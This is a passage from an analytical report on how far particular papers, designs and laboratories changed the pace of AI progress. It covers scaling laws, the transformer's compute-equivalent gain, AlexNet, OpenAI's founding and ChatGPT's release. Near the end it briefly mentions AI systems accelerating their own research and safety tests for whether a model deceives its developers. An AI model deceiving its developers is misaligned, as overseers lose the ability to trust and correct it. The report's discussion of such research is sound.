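In a second experiment, published in 2008, Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity counts partway through, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded. The false ranking became partly true for most songs because visitors followed it, but the very best songs gradually recovered. In Page's terms, early events had a lasting effect on the middling songs but a fading effect on the best ones.

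Visitors to the Music Lab could download as many songs as they liked, and a song doesn't have to work with other people's songs, so the experiment measures the effect of imitation alone. Compatibility and switching costs would presumably have made early luck last longer. On the other hand, listeners' tastes vary widely, and a buyer of industrial equipment can usually measure performance more objectively than a listener can judge an unknown band.

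### When to expect an accident to last

These cases suggest three conditions under which an accident of design is likely to last. Researchers can measure all three for any part of AI development.

For an early choice to last, users need to be compatible with one another, or with equipment and skills they already have. To check this for AI, a researcher could take a working program and record how long a competent team needs to move it to another company's model or another make of chip. If the move takes an afternoon, little holds the early choice in place. Cheap converters weaken this condition. Software can often translate between two formats, while a railway has no cheap way to run one train on two gauges.

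Switching must also cost the people who pay for it more than they would gain. The 83 hours of retraining and the $5 billion for Spain's railways are examples of such costs. For AI, the costs include new chips, rewritten software, retrained staff and trial runs to get an unfamiliar design working. The trained model itself is less of an obstacle than it might seem, because a company that trains its next model from scratch replaces the whole model at once. This is like a railway replacing all its track and trains on the same day, which real railways almost never do.

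The third condition is that the rivals differ little in quality, or that nobody can tell which is better until most people have chosen. In the Music Lab, luck mattered most for middling songs. To test this condition in AI, researchers could give two designs the same training compute and the same amount of careful tuning, then compare the results, ideally at several model sizes, because a design that lags in small models may lead in large ones. A large and growing gap would make it hard for an early accident to keep the worse design in use.

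Standards tend to be harder to change when many separate parties must act together. American railways agreed on a common gauge fairly quickly once they had merged into large systems and begun to cooperate, while the scattered owners of British coal wagons never managed a similar change. An AI company that designs its own chips, writes its own software and trains its own models can change all of them at once. A standard shared by thousands of independent firms would be much harder to leave, even if all of them knew of something better.

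## How much one paper or design changed: computing power against particular ideas

Many people who follow AI think its progress depends mainly on how much computing power developers use. If so, no single paper can have mattered much, because without its method somebody would have reached the same result a little later with more chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of charts from a research group that tracks the industry, takes roughly this view and calls the story "dominated by scale".

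Hardly anyone disputes that AI systems have improved as developers used more training compute, but it is much less certain that the same compute would have brought similar progress with different methods.

### How fast training compute has grown

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Epoch AI puts the plausible range at four- to sixfold a year. Training compute for AI models of all kinds has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of this growth to higher spending.

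Cheaper chips explain much less of the growth in compute. A dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. At 49% a year, a fixed budget would buy about 11 times as much compute after six years, not 10,000 times.

Most of the growth in compute therefore came from decisions to spend more money. Companies spent more because they expected larger models to be better, and they expected this partly because of particular papers and models. So even the progress that came from more compute depended partly on ideas.

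### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size and the amount of data its developer trains it on. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, now part of Google, published the best-known one in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. $N$ is how many adjustable numbers the model has, and $D$ is how many tokens of text it learns from. The other symbols are constants that researchers estimate by training many models. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. Training takes about $6ND$ operations.

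Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 0.34 and $\beta$ at 0.28. Doubling the model's size therefore removes about 21% of the loss due to limited size, and doubling the data removes about 18% of the loss due to limited data. These improvements are modest, but a company can predict them before spending the money.

This regularity is the best argument for the compute view. If you know a model's size and the amount of training data, you can estimate its loss without knowing who developed it. But the formula's constants describe one design, the transformer, trained in one way. Another design could have different constants, so the formula cannot show that the choice of design was unimportant.

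### Measuring what a method is worth

Researchers express the value of a better method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to produce the same improvement without the method. If a method lets a developer reach the same loss with a quarter of the operations, its gain is 4. Effective compute is the actual compute multiplied by this gain. A developer who adopts this method and uses ten times as much compute as before has 40 times as much effective compute.

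*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), a guest article in Epoch AI's newsletter, distinguishes methods that help models of any size from compute-dependent methods, which do little until models are large. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago tested several methods on a language model with 165 million adjustable numbers, about a tenth the size of OpenAI's GPT-2. Three methods that help at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times. One of them, FlashAttention, mainly saves time by using the chip's memory better, so the gain doesn't come only from doing fewer operations.

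Josephson credits the transformer with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. That figure comes from existing research, not from the team's own experiments.

Compute-dependent methods can look worthless at first. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, reduces the memory that a transformer needs. Memory was not a major concern for the small models of the time, and Josephson's team found no gain from it in training. Developers later used multi-query attention in several much larger models, including Google's PaLM.

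### What the transformer was worth

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which effective model size and effective data grow each year even if the actual amounts stay the same. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 14 months.

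Ho and colleagues then gave transformers a separate advantage in the formula and estimated it at a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the usual rate. The uncertainty is large, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7, or from a little over a year of progress to almost four. They attribute 60% to 95% of the overall improvement in performance to greater scale and the rest to algorithms.

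Anson Ho has since criticised this method in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The method assumes that all developers have equally good techniques at any given time, which is false. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate of progress could be up to nine times slower than estimated.

An experiment by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, avoids some of these problems. They trained transformers and LSTMs (the standard recurrent networks before 2017) at a series of small sizes. The transformers' advantage grew with scale. The LSTMs needed about eight times as much compute as the transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

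Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to larger budgets. They estimated that the transformer's gain was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels. All the innovations they considered together gave a 3,360-fold gain by 2023, and the transformer accounted for 72% of it on a logarithmic scale. Most of the other design changes gave less than a twofold gain.

The large figures depend on a very long extrapolation. The biggest LSTM in the experiment had about 20 million adjustable numbers, and 2023 compute levels were roughly 100,000 times higher than those at which the team compared the two designs. Gundlach and colleagues also accept that better settings for the LSTMs might narrow the gap, since researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers but very little time on LSTMs.

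They also found that the gains overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from the changes they tested on small models gives a 21.7-fold combined gain, but the actual gain was 7.9-fold. So a field that missed one of these changes would probably lose less than that change's measured gain, because the others would partly make up for it.

### What came after the transformer

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the contributions of text and training recipes to seven years of progress within the transformer family. They took a published recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with combinations of the two. At their largest budget, newer text produced a gain of 12.0 and newer recipes a gain of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

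*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) had reached a similar conclusion without such an experiment. Much of this improvement came from collecting more web pages and filtering them better, which many groups could do by trial and error. If one of those groups had never existed, the others probably would not have been delayed for long.

However, Patel and Han warn against concluding that research on models was unimportant. Large training runs tend to fail because memory runs out or the model's numbers grow out of control, and much of this research made such runs possible. A compute-equivalent gain compares the computing power needed for two runs that both work, so it leaves out this benefit.

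### Dividing the credit

When a method's gain grows with scale, nobody can cleanly divide the credit between the method and the compute. Suppose a new design trained with 1 unit of compute matches the old design trained with 10, and with 1,000 units matches the old design trained with 100,000. A field that switches designs and goes from 1 unit to 1,000 has multiplied its effective compute by 100,000.

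If the field adopts the new design first, the design contributes a factor of 10 and the added compute a factor of 10,000. If it adds the compute first, the compute contributes a factor of 1,000 and the design a factor of 100. On a logarithmic scale, the design's share is 20% in the first case and 40% in the second. Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, which average over the possible orders and would give 30% here. That is a reasonable convention, but we can't learn from it what would have happened without the design or without the added compute.

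Estimates of progress over time also depend on which model is used for comparison. The latest transformers that Gundlach and colleagues considered seem to gain 63% a year from better algorithms when compared with LSTMs, but when they are compared with ordinary transformers, their gain stays constant at a factor of 2, which implies no algorithmic improvement over time. The apparently steady series of inventions may largely be one invention that became more valuable as companies bought more chips.

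If most of the measured progress in algorithms came from the transformer, one design mattered far more than the view that computing power drives AI progress implies. But most of the transformer's value appeared only because spending on computing power kept growing, so the design doesn't explain the progress on its own either.

### From a gain to a delay

A gain can be converted into a counterfactual delay. If effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, a field that lacks a method with gain $G$ falls behind by

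$$\frac{\ln G}{\ln g}\ \text{years.}$$

If effective compute grows fourfold a year, a 16-fold gain equals two years of growth, since $4 \times 4 = 16$.

Growth may be faster than that. If compute grows fivefold a year and better methods and data multiply its effect by three, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The factor of three is rough, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that several well-known estimates near it measure quite different things.

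| Innovation | Gain | Delay at fourfold growth | Delay at 15-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three methods combined (Josephson) | 3.5 | 11 months | 6 months |
| Transformer (Ho and colleagues) | 7.2 | 17 months | 9 months |
| Transformer at 2017 compute (Gundlach and colleagues) | 77 | 3.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Transformer at 2023 compute (Gundlach and colleagues) | 352 | 4.2 years | 2.2 years |

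For the transformer, fourfold growth is probably the better guide, since some of the faster growth may itself be due to the transformer.

All these estimates of delay assume that nobody else finds the method or a substitute. If another group finds it six months later, the field catches up at about that point, however large the gain. They also assume that companies would have bought just as many chips without the method, which is doubtful for a design that persuaded them to invest.

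### AlexNet

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, now called AlexNet, in a contest to recognise objects in photographs from ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled pictures. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Within about a year, most of the leading entrants were using convolutional networks.

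Others had already run convolutional networks on graphics chips before the Toronto team trained AlexNet on two of them. Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues at Microsoft did so in 2006 to read documents. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland won a contest to recognise German traffic signs with a network trained on graphics chips. The network made fewer mistakes than people did.

AlexNet's absence would probably have delayed the field by only a year or two, because the method was already working elsewhere. The Swiss result came first but did not cause a comparable change. ImageNet had over a million training pictures and a well-known annual contest, so success there was much harder to dismiss. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues had spent years assembling the collection while most researchers were working on better algorithms rather than larger data sets. ImageNet's absence might well have caused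 a longer delay than AlexNet's.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) describes AlexNet as a tipping point in the hardware lottery, after which researchers concentrated on methods that suited existing chips. The details of AlexNet's design mattered much less. By 2019, according to work that Ho and colleagues cite, training a network to the same accuracy took 44 times less compute than in 2012.

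### The transformer and its rivals

Attention is older than the transformer. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added it to a recurrent network for translation, so that the network could draw on any word of the original sentence as it translated. In 2016 Ankur Parikh and colleagues at Google used attention without a recurrent network to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of those colleagues, later helped invent the transformer.

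Other researchers were also trying to get rid of the slow word-by-word processing. About a month before the transformer paper, Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook published a translation system that combined attention with a convolutional network and could process all the words of a sentence in parallel during training. The smaller of the two main models in the transformer paper scored higher on a standard test of English-to-German translation, 27.3 against 25.2, and used about a third as much training compute.

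Without the transformer, the field would therefore probably have moved on from the LSTMs of 2016. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with a basic LSTM that had no attention, and deliberately left out later improvements to recurrent networks. Their gains of 77 and 352 probably overstate what the field would have lost, because researchers would have had Facebook's design and several years to improve it.

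Later rivals to the transformer suggest what else was possible. In 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, which carries a running memory forward as a recurrent network does but can still be trained in parallel. Mamba models with up to about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice their size. The following year a team led by NVIDIA researchers trained Mamba models and transformers with 8 billion parameters on the same data. Pure Mamba did as well or better on many tasks but did worse on those that required copying from earlier text. A hybrid, in which only about 7% of the layers used attention, beat the transformer on all 12 of the team's standard tests.

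In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot reported a similar result for a larger hybrid, Kimi Linear, which replaced three-quarters of its full attention layers with recurrent layers that need less computation. So the field isn't locked in to the pure transformer as typists are to QWERTY. The hybrids still need some attention, which suggests that attention is hard to do without, but that removing every recurrent part, as the 2017 paper did, was one of several workable choices.

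These rivals are not independent evidence of what would have happened without the transformer, because their inventors already knew how well it worked and reused much of the software and training practice developed around it. Mamba appeared six years after the transformer. If researchers had needed that long to find a good alternative, the delay could have been several years, although they would presumably have looked harder without the transformer.

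### A scaling law that was wrong

An influential paper can also send a field in the wrong direction. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, published a scaling law. Based on it, they advised developers with ten times as much compute to make their models about 5.5 times larger but train them on only about 1.8 times as much text.

Developers then trained several very large models on little text for their size. In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues argued that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a model, Chinchilla, with about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher.

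| Model | Adjustable numbers | Tokens of training text | Tokens per adjustable number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla performed better than Gopher on nearly every test, although it was a quarter of the size, because it was trained on more text. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, with their estimates of the constants, limited size adds only 0.05 to Gopher's loss, but limited data adds 0.25. For Chinchilla the figures are 0.08 and 0.16. The extra text therefore lowered the loss by more than the smaller size raised it, and the part of the loss that a developer can reduce fell by almost a fifth.

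Gundlach and colleagues summarise what later researchers found wrong with the 2020 law. Kaplan and colleagues had tested small models, left some of the adjustable numbers out of their count, and kept the opening phase of training the same length for every model. The two laws lead to similar choices for small models but increasingly different ones as models grow, so the mistake was hard to notice before companies had spent a lot of money.

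Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting the 2020 advice had the same effect as multiplying computing power by 3.7 at the compute levels of 2023, and Ho and colleagues calculate a factor of two to four. If computing power grows fourfold a year, a factor of 3.7 equals about 11 months of growth. This assumes that developers had followed the 2020 advice, and Gundlach and colleagues note that nobody knows what recipe many of them used. The 2020 paper also showed that performance improved smoothly over a huge range of computing budgets, which encouraged companies to build larger models. On balance, it may have brought capable AI closer, even with the wrong recipe.

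The mistake lasted just over two years and had little effect afterward, because a company could adopt the Chinchilla recipe for its next model without replacing its chips or retraining its staff. Patel and Han report that developers now train leading models on up to 100 times as much text as that recipe recommends for their size, because they want smaller models, which are cheaper to run once customers are using them. In Page's terms, the 2020 paper affected what happened next but not where the field settled.

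### Was GPT-4 two years late?

Barnett and colleagues based their estimate that enough compute for GPT-4 existed by about 2020, two years before its training, on NVIDIA's revenue.

A rough calculation supports the date, at least for the world as a whole. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. NVIDIA's A100, a chip introduced in 2020, can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second, and a large training run might achieve a third of that. A three-month run would need about 25,000 chips. At around $10,000 each, they would cost $250 million, or roughly 4% of the $6.7 billion in revenue from NVIDIA's data-centre business in the financial year ending January 2021.

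That doesn't mean any one developer could have used so many chips in 2020. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that even now much of the world's AI compute lies outside the leading laboratories. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and GPT-4 took more than 60 times as many. At fivefold growth a year, an increase of that size takes about two and a half years, so GPT-4 came about when the trend in the largest training runs suggested it would. The two years were mostly the time one company needed to raise the money and learn to use that many chips at once.

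A more serious problem with the inference is that the compute needed for a GPT-4-level model depends on the design. If the gain of 352 is right, an LSTM would have needed at least $7 \times 10^{27}$ operations to match GPT-4, which is 14 times the largest training run that Epoch AI had recorded by mid-2026. On these figures, the compute for a GPT-4-level LSTM wasn't available in 2020. The extrapolation is shaky and ignores every alternative to the LSTM. But whatever the exact number, Barnett and colleagues' date assumes the transformer, so it can't show that AI would have arrived on schedule without it.

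Their example better supports the narrower claim that once the transformer was public and OpenAI had shown that larger models were better, the remaining obstacles to GPT-4 were mainly money and engineering, which several other companies could have overcome.

### Two explanations from Google DeepMind

Even developers can find it hard to say why a new model is better. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored above the company's own trend for its models. The company's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), attributes the result to more compute and greater organisational investment, and finds no significant speed-up from AI doing AI research.

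The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account a month later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts may be compatible, since the report concerns one model and the company released others in the meantime. Neither Argon's score nor the later gains came with a published experiment that would let outsiders separate the causes.

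There is stronger evidence of such a speed-up at Anthropic. In November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's view that AI's own research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

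If AI systems do more of the research, a company can use compute to search for ideas as well as to train models. It would then matter less if a particular paper were never written, because many copies of an AI system could look for the same result. They would still have to test what they found, and Josephson's review suggests that the benefits of the most valuable methods appear only in large, expensive experiments.

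## How much one laboratory or product release changed

Experiments on that scale need an organisation that will pay for them, and very few can. Progress might therefore depend less on particular papers than on whether a particular laboratory exists and what it decides to release.

A laboratory's lead over its nearest rival gives only a rough estimate of what the laboratory changed. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and the Chinese company Huawei published a language model of about the same size 11 months later. Huawei's engineers had the advantage of knowing that GPT-3 worked, so without OpenAI the world might have waited longer than 11 months. But a rival that sees somebody else finish first may turn to other work, so the wait might also have been shorter. Nobody can rerun 2020 without OpenAI to find out which effect is larger. Occasionally, though, chance removes an important person,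 and researchers can compare what followed with what would normally have happened.

### National leaders who died in office

Presidents and prime ministers often lose office because the economy is doing badly, so a change in growth after they leave doesn't show that they caused it. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents, since such deaths come at essentially random times. Among 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries since 1945, they found 57 such deaths with enough data on growth. For each, they compared average growth in the five years before and after the death, leaving out the year of the death.

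Growth changes from one five-year period to the next whoever is in charge, so Jones and Olken tested whether it changed more than usual:

$$J = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{Z}\frac{\Delta_i^2}{2\sigma_i^2/T}$$

Here $Z$ is the number of deaths, $\Delta_i$ is the change in growth across death $i$, $\sigma_i^2$ is the normal yearly variance of growth in that country, and $T$ is five years. If leaders made no difference, $J$ would be about 1. It was 1.31, and chance would produce a value that high 2% to 6% of the time, depending on the test. Jones and Olken infer that a leader one standard deviation better than another raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points.

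That is a large effect, but it could not be detected in any one country. Yearly growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 points, so chance alone would typically move a five-year average by 3.8 points. A $J$ of 1.31 raises this to 4.3. The history of a single leader or laboratory is therefore weak evidence of influence, even when the change after their arrival looks large.

Leaders mattered, but a death was as likely to help as to harm, so the average change was almost exactly zero. The effect depended on how much power the leader had. It was about 2.1 points for the 29 autocrats, and Jones and Olken could not detect any effect for the 22 democrats. Among autocrats, it was strongest where there were no political parties. On policy, inflation changed after autocrats died, but there was no persuasive evidence of a change in trade, public spending or war.

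A president who dies is replaced within days, so this study compares the effects of different leaders rather than the effect of having no leader. It is therefore better evidence of what a different chief executive would have done with OpenAI than of what would have happened without the company.

### Scientists who died early

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined a case closer to AI research, that of scientific fields whose leading scientist died. Of nearly 13,000 elite life scientists, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. The paper compared 3,076 small fields in which these 452 had worked with 31,142 similar fields whose leading scientist had lived.

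After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field than they otherwise would have, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years the gain had made up for the loss, so the field's total output fell little.

The content did change. Most of the extra papers came from people who had done little or no work in the field before. These papers addressed the field's main topics but drew on ideas from elsewhere, and the number of papers that cited nothing from within the field rose by about 14%. The extra papers were also unusually good, at least by citations. The number that were among the most cited 1% of all papers rose by 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

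Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders had stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous scientist. The scientists who died do not seem to have kept newcomers out on purpose. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the committees that award government grants, and only three had edited journals.

If AI were like these fields, removing a leading laboratory would slow total progress only a little but would change whose ideas everyone else pursued. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences such as particle physics, where the equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do most of the work. AI in 2015 was still much like biology, with many small groups, but work on the largest models is now more like particle physics. The scientists had also published for decades before they died, and their rivals could build on all of that work, whereas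 a laboratory that was never founded would have published nothing for others to use.

### Founding OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If so, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). The founders of Mechanize held much the same view of inevitability ten years later, but Altman drew a different conclusion from it. OpenAI was his attempt to change who led the development of AI and how people used it.

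Musk told a different story in 2026, when his lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. He traced the company's origin to an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who, Fortune (2026) reports, had called him a "specieist" for putting the survival of humans above that of AI. That would make a small event, one insult between friends, the origin of OpenAI. But Altman's email doesn't mention the quarrel, and the quarrel may explain why Musk agreed to help but not why anyone asked him. The trial didn't settle the matter. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission.

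The emails do show how much was still undecided in the last weeks before the announcement. The founders had planned to announce $100 million in funding. Musk thought this would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, so he told them to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not give. OpenAI (2024) later reported that the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The project therefore went ahead on not much more than the $100 million the founders had first planned to announce.

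Recruiting was an even closer call. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI was announced, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone OpenAI had hired. Musk asked whether Ilya Sutskever, one of the inventors of AlexNet, had firmly agreed to join. Altman replied at 12.15 that Sutskever had just given his word. The announcement was due at 1.30, and that day Fortune (2015) reported that Sutskever, until then a research scientist at Google, was OpenAI's research director.

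Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have survived if Sutskever had refused to join. Altman and Musk clearly thought he mattered a great deal, and most of the other founding researchers had better-paid alternatives. Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year, while OpenAI's first offers were $175,000.

Without OpenAI, these people would still have worked on AI, most of them probably at Google or Facebook, where they would have had far more computing power. Musk testified that Google in 2015 had all the money, computers and talent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He was a party to the case, but an estimate that Sutskever made for private use in July 2017 supports his claim about computers. Sutskever put Google's main AI research group at about 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's at 15,000 to 20,000, while OpenAI had 600.

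OpenAI also nearly became a different organisation after its founding. In September 2017 the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that Musk would initially have controlled. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, came close to accepting. Then they wrote to Musk that the structure could leave one person in absolute control of general AI, and the talks collapsed within minutes. If the study of presidents' deaths is any guide, this refusal mattered more than an ordinary choice of chief executive, because a leader's character has the most effect when there are few limits on the leader's power.

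Musk left OpenAI in 2018 after proposing that it join Tesla. That December he said that without dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of remaining relevant beside Google was 0%, "Not 1%." He thought it needed billions of dollars a year, and it did eventually raise such sums. Even so, Musk, a founder who knew the staff and the finances, had not foreseen that OpenAI would lead the field within a few years.

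### The bet on language models

The founders did not set up OpenAI to build language models. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that the field was doing badly with language. On 12 June 2017, the day the transformer paper appeared online, he sent Musk an update calling self-play a key path to general intelligence. In self-play, programs improve by competing against one another. A month later he expected robotics to be completely solved within three years. In January 2018 Brockman still called self-play OpenAI's credible path. Altman began his December 2018 update with the video game Dota and robot hands, then turned to language, where he hoped for short stories and a good dialogue program the following year.

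OpenAI (2024) published these emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* as part of its dispute with Musk, and blacked out passages in several. OpenAI had released its first GPT model six months before Altman's update, so language was getting more attention inside the company than the emails suggest. But they are good evidence that the bet on language grew out of one project among several. OpenAI had committed to scale before it bet on language. In the same June 2017 update, Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly, a belief that would have supported work on Dota as much as work on language.

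OpenAI's rivals were already working on language models. In October 2018 Google published BERT, which was about three times the size of the first GPT. Google's T5 followed in October 2019, and Microsoft published a model with 17 billion parameters in February 2020. GPT-3 was ten times as large as Microsoft's model.

If OpenAI had not trained GPT-3, a rough calculation suggests that a rival would have reached the same training compute about ten months later. T5, released in October 2019, used about a tenth as much. At fivefold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, so a rival would have reached GPT-3's compute around March 2021. But the fivefold trend includes OpenAI's own models and those of companies trying to catch up with it. If compute had grown only 2.5-fold a year without OpenAI, the increase would have taken two and a half years, and the delay would have been nearly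 two years.

The delay could have been longer if nobody else had wanted to spend so much on predicting text. Microsoft's model is only weak evidence that another large company would have, because Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI seven months earlier and so was hardly independent. Google is stronger evidence. It had invented the transformer, it had the chips, and T5 was a systematic study of what larger language models could do. Ten months to two years seems a fair range for the delay, with some chance of more.

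### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The model behind it came from a series that OpenAI had finished training early that year, and outside programmers could already pay to use similar models. For ChatGPT, OpenAI added further training for conversation and a free web page where anyone could type to the model.

Hardly anyone at the time treated ChatGPT's release as a turning point. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, later said that the board learned of it from Twitter. Two months before the release, Altman had emailed the board about a quite different plan. In the email, which Willison (2026) quotes from the trial exhibits, he proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do this before the British company Stability or anyone else did, partly to make it harder for new competitors to get funding.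 OpenAI released no such model for almost three years, but Meta released one, LLaMA, less than five months after the email, so competitors had access to such a model anyway.

Several other organisations had a chatbot by then:

- Google had described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and a better one, LaMDA, in May 2021, but let the public use neither freely. LaMDA was convincing enough that in June 2022 a Google engineer publicly claimed it was sentient.
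- Noam Shazeer, the co-inventor of the transformer, had left Google in 2021 after failing to persuade it to release such a chatbot. His new company, Character.AI, opened its own to the public in September 2022.
- Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021, trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. It used the model for safety research instead of releasing it.

The main effect of ChatGPT's release on rivals was to make them stop holding back their own chatbots, which they did within four months. Google had held back because it was worried about its reputation, and Anthropic because it did not want to speed up a race. ChatGPT weakened both reasons. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public a week later, on 21 March.

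If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in November 2022, it would probably have released something similar soon. techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* quotes a trial exhibit, a 2023 draft of a book chapter about a dinner at Bill Gates's house on 24 August 2022. According to the draft, Altman privately demonstrated a forthcoming ChatGPT at the dinner, running on GPT-4. The draft's writers may have applied the name "ChatGPT" in hindsight. But GPT-4 did come out on 14 March 2023, and a chat product based on it would have attracted just as much attention. The shortest plausible delay is therefore about three and a half months.

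The longest plausible delay is harder to estimate. Google had kept LaMDA from general use for 18 months when ChatGPT appeared, and without a competitor it might have waited another 18. Character.AI was already open to the public, but it mainly offered conversation with invented characters rather than help with work. If OpenAI had not existed in 2022, a general assistant with a mass audience might have arrived up to a year and a half later.

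### Founders who worried about safety

The invented "quiet" history at the start of this report removes much more than one company. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had warned about dangerous AI since the early 2000s, never talks to the people who in reality founded DeepMind and OpenAI, and no prominent scientist shares his worry. Nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. AlexNet and the transformer still appear, but cloud providers sell language models as dull business software.

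In this history, companies don't train models on the scale of GPT-4 until 2026, about three years late. Chips have improved by then, so training costs a few million dollars instead of a hundred million or more. Once companies notice that larger models work better, they scale up very quickly. By 2028 they have mostly caught up with a timeline much like the real one, but with almost no research on keeping such systems under control. The author concludes that without the people who worried about AI, the world would have developed it only a little later and with far less caution.

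Catching up is less certain than the story suggests. If a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, three years would cut the cost of training GPT-4 to about a third, or some $30 million. Reaching a few million would also require researchers to keep finding better methods almost as quickly as they actually did. That seems unlikely in a world where nobody cared about large models and demand for AI chips was much lower. The delay from a late start could therefore have lasted longer than the author supposes.

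One reader replied that a world without Yudkowsky or Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote about similar dangers, would look much more like ours. Thinking machines were already a staple of science fiction and introductory philosophy courses. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and popular authors were predicting when computers would overtake people. Yudkowsky introduced founders to investors, but many other people were looking for similar opportunities. On this view, he sped up progress, which would otherwise have been six months to a year behind by 2025. The author answered that technologies do stall when nobody is excited about them, as solar power did for decades, and that it was not obvious that Microsoft and Facebook would have focused on language models.

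The two disagree about the date by a couple of years, but they agree about safety. The reader also expected different companies in the lead, less attention to catastrophe, and less work on making AI do what people intend. So the founders could have been replaceable catalysts and still have changed the character of the field.

Part of that change can be traced to June 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published a way to train a system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. They wanted to give machines goals that are too hard to write down as a formula. OpenAI later used the method to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and then to make ChatGPT. In the invented history, companies skip this step because collecting the judgements costs too much.

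Companies less concerned about safety might not have skipped training on human feedback for long, because it was very good for business. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, though GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger, so any company that tried the method would have had a reason to continue. Concern about safety probably brought it forward by some years. Other safety work that earns no money, such as tests for whether a model deceives its developers, is more likely to have depended on who founded the companies.

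### How replaceable a leading laboratory is now

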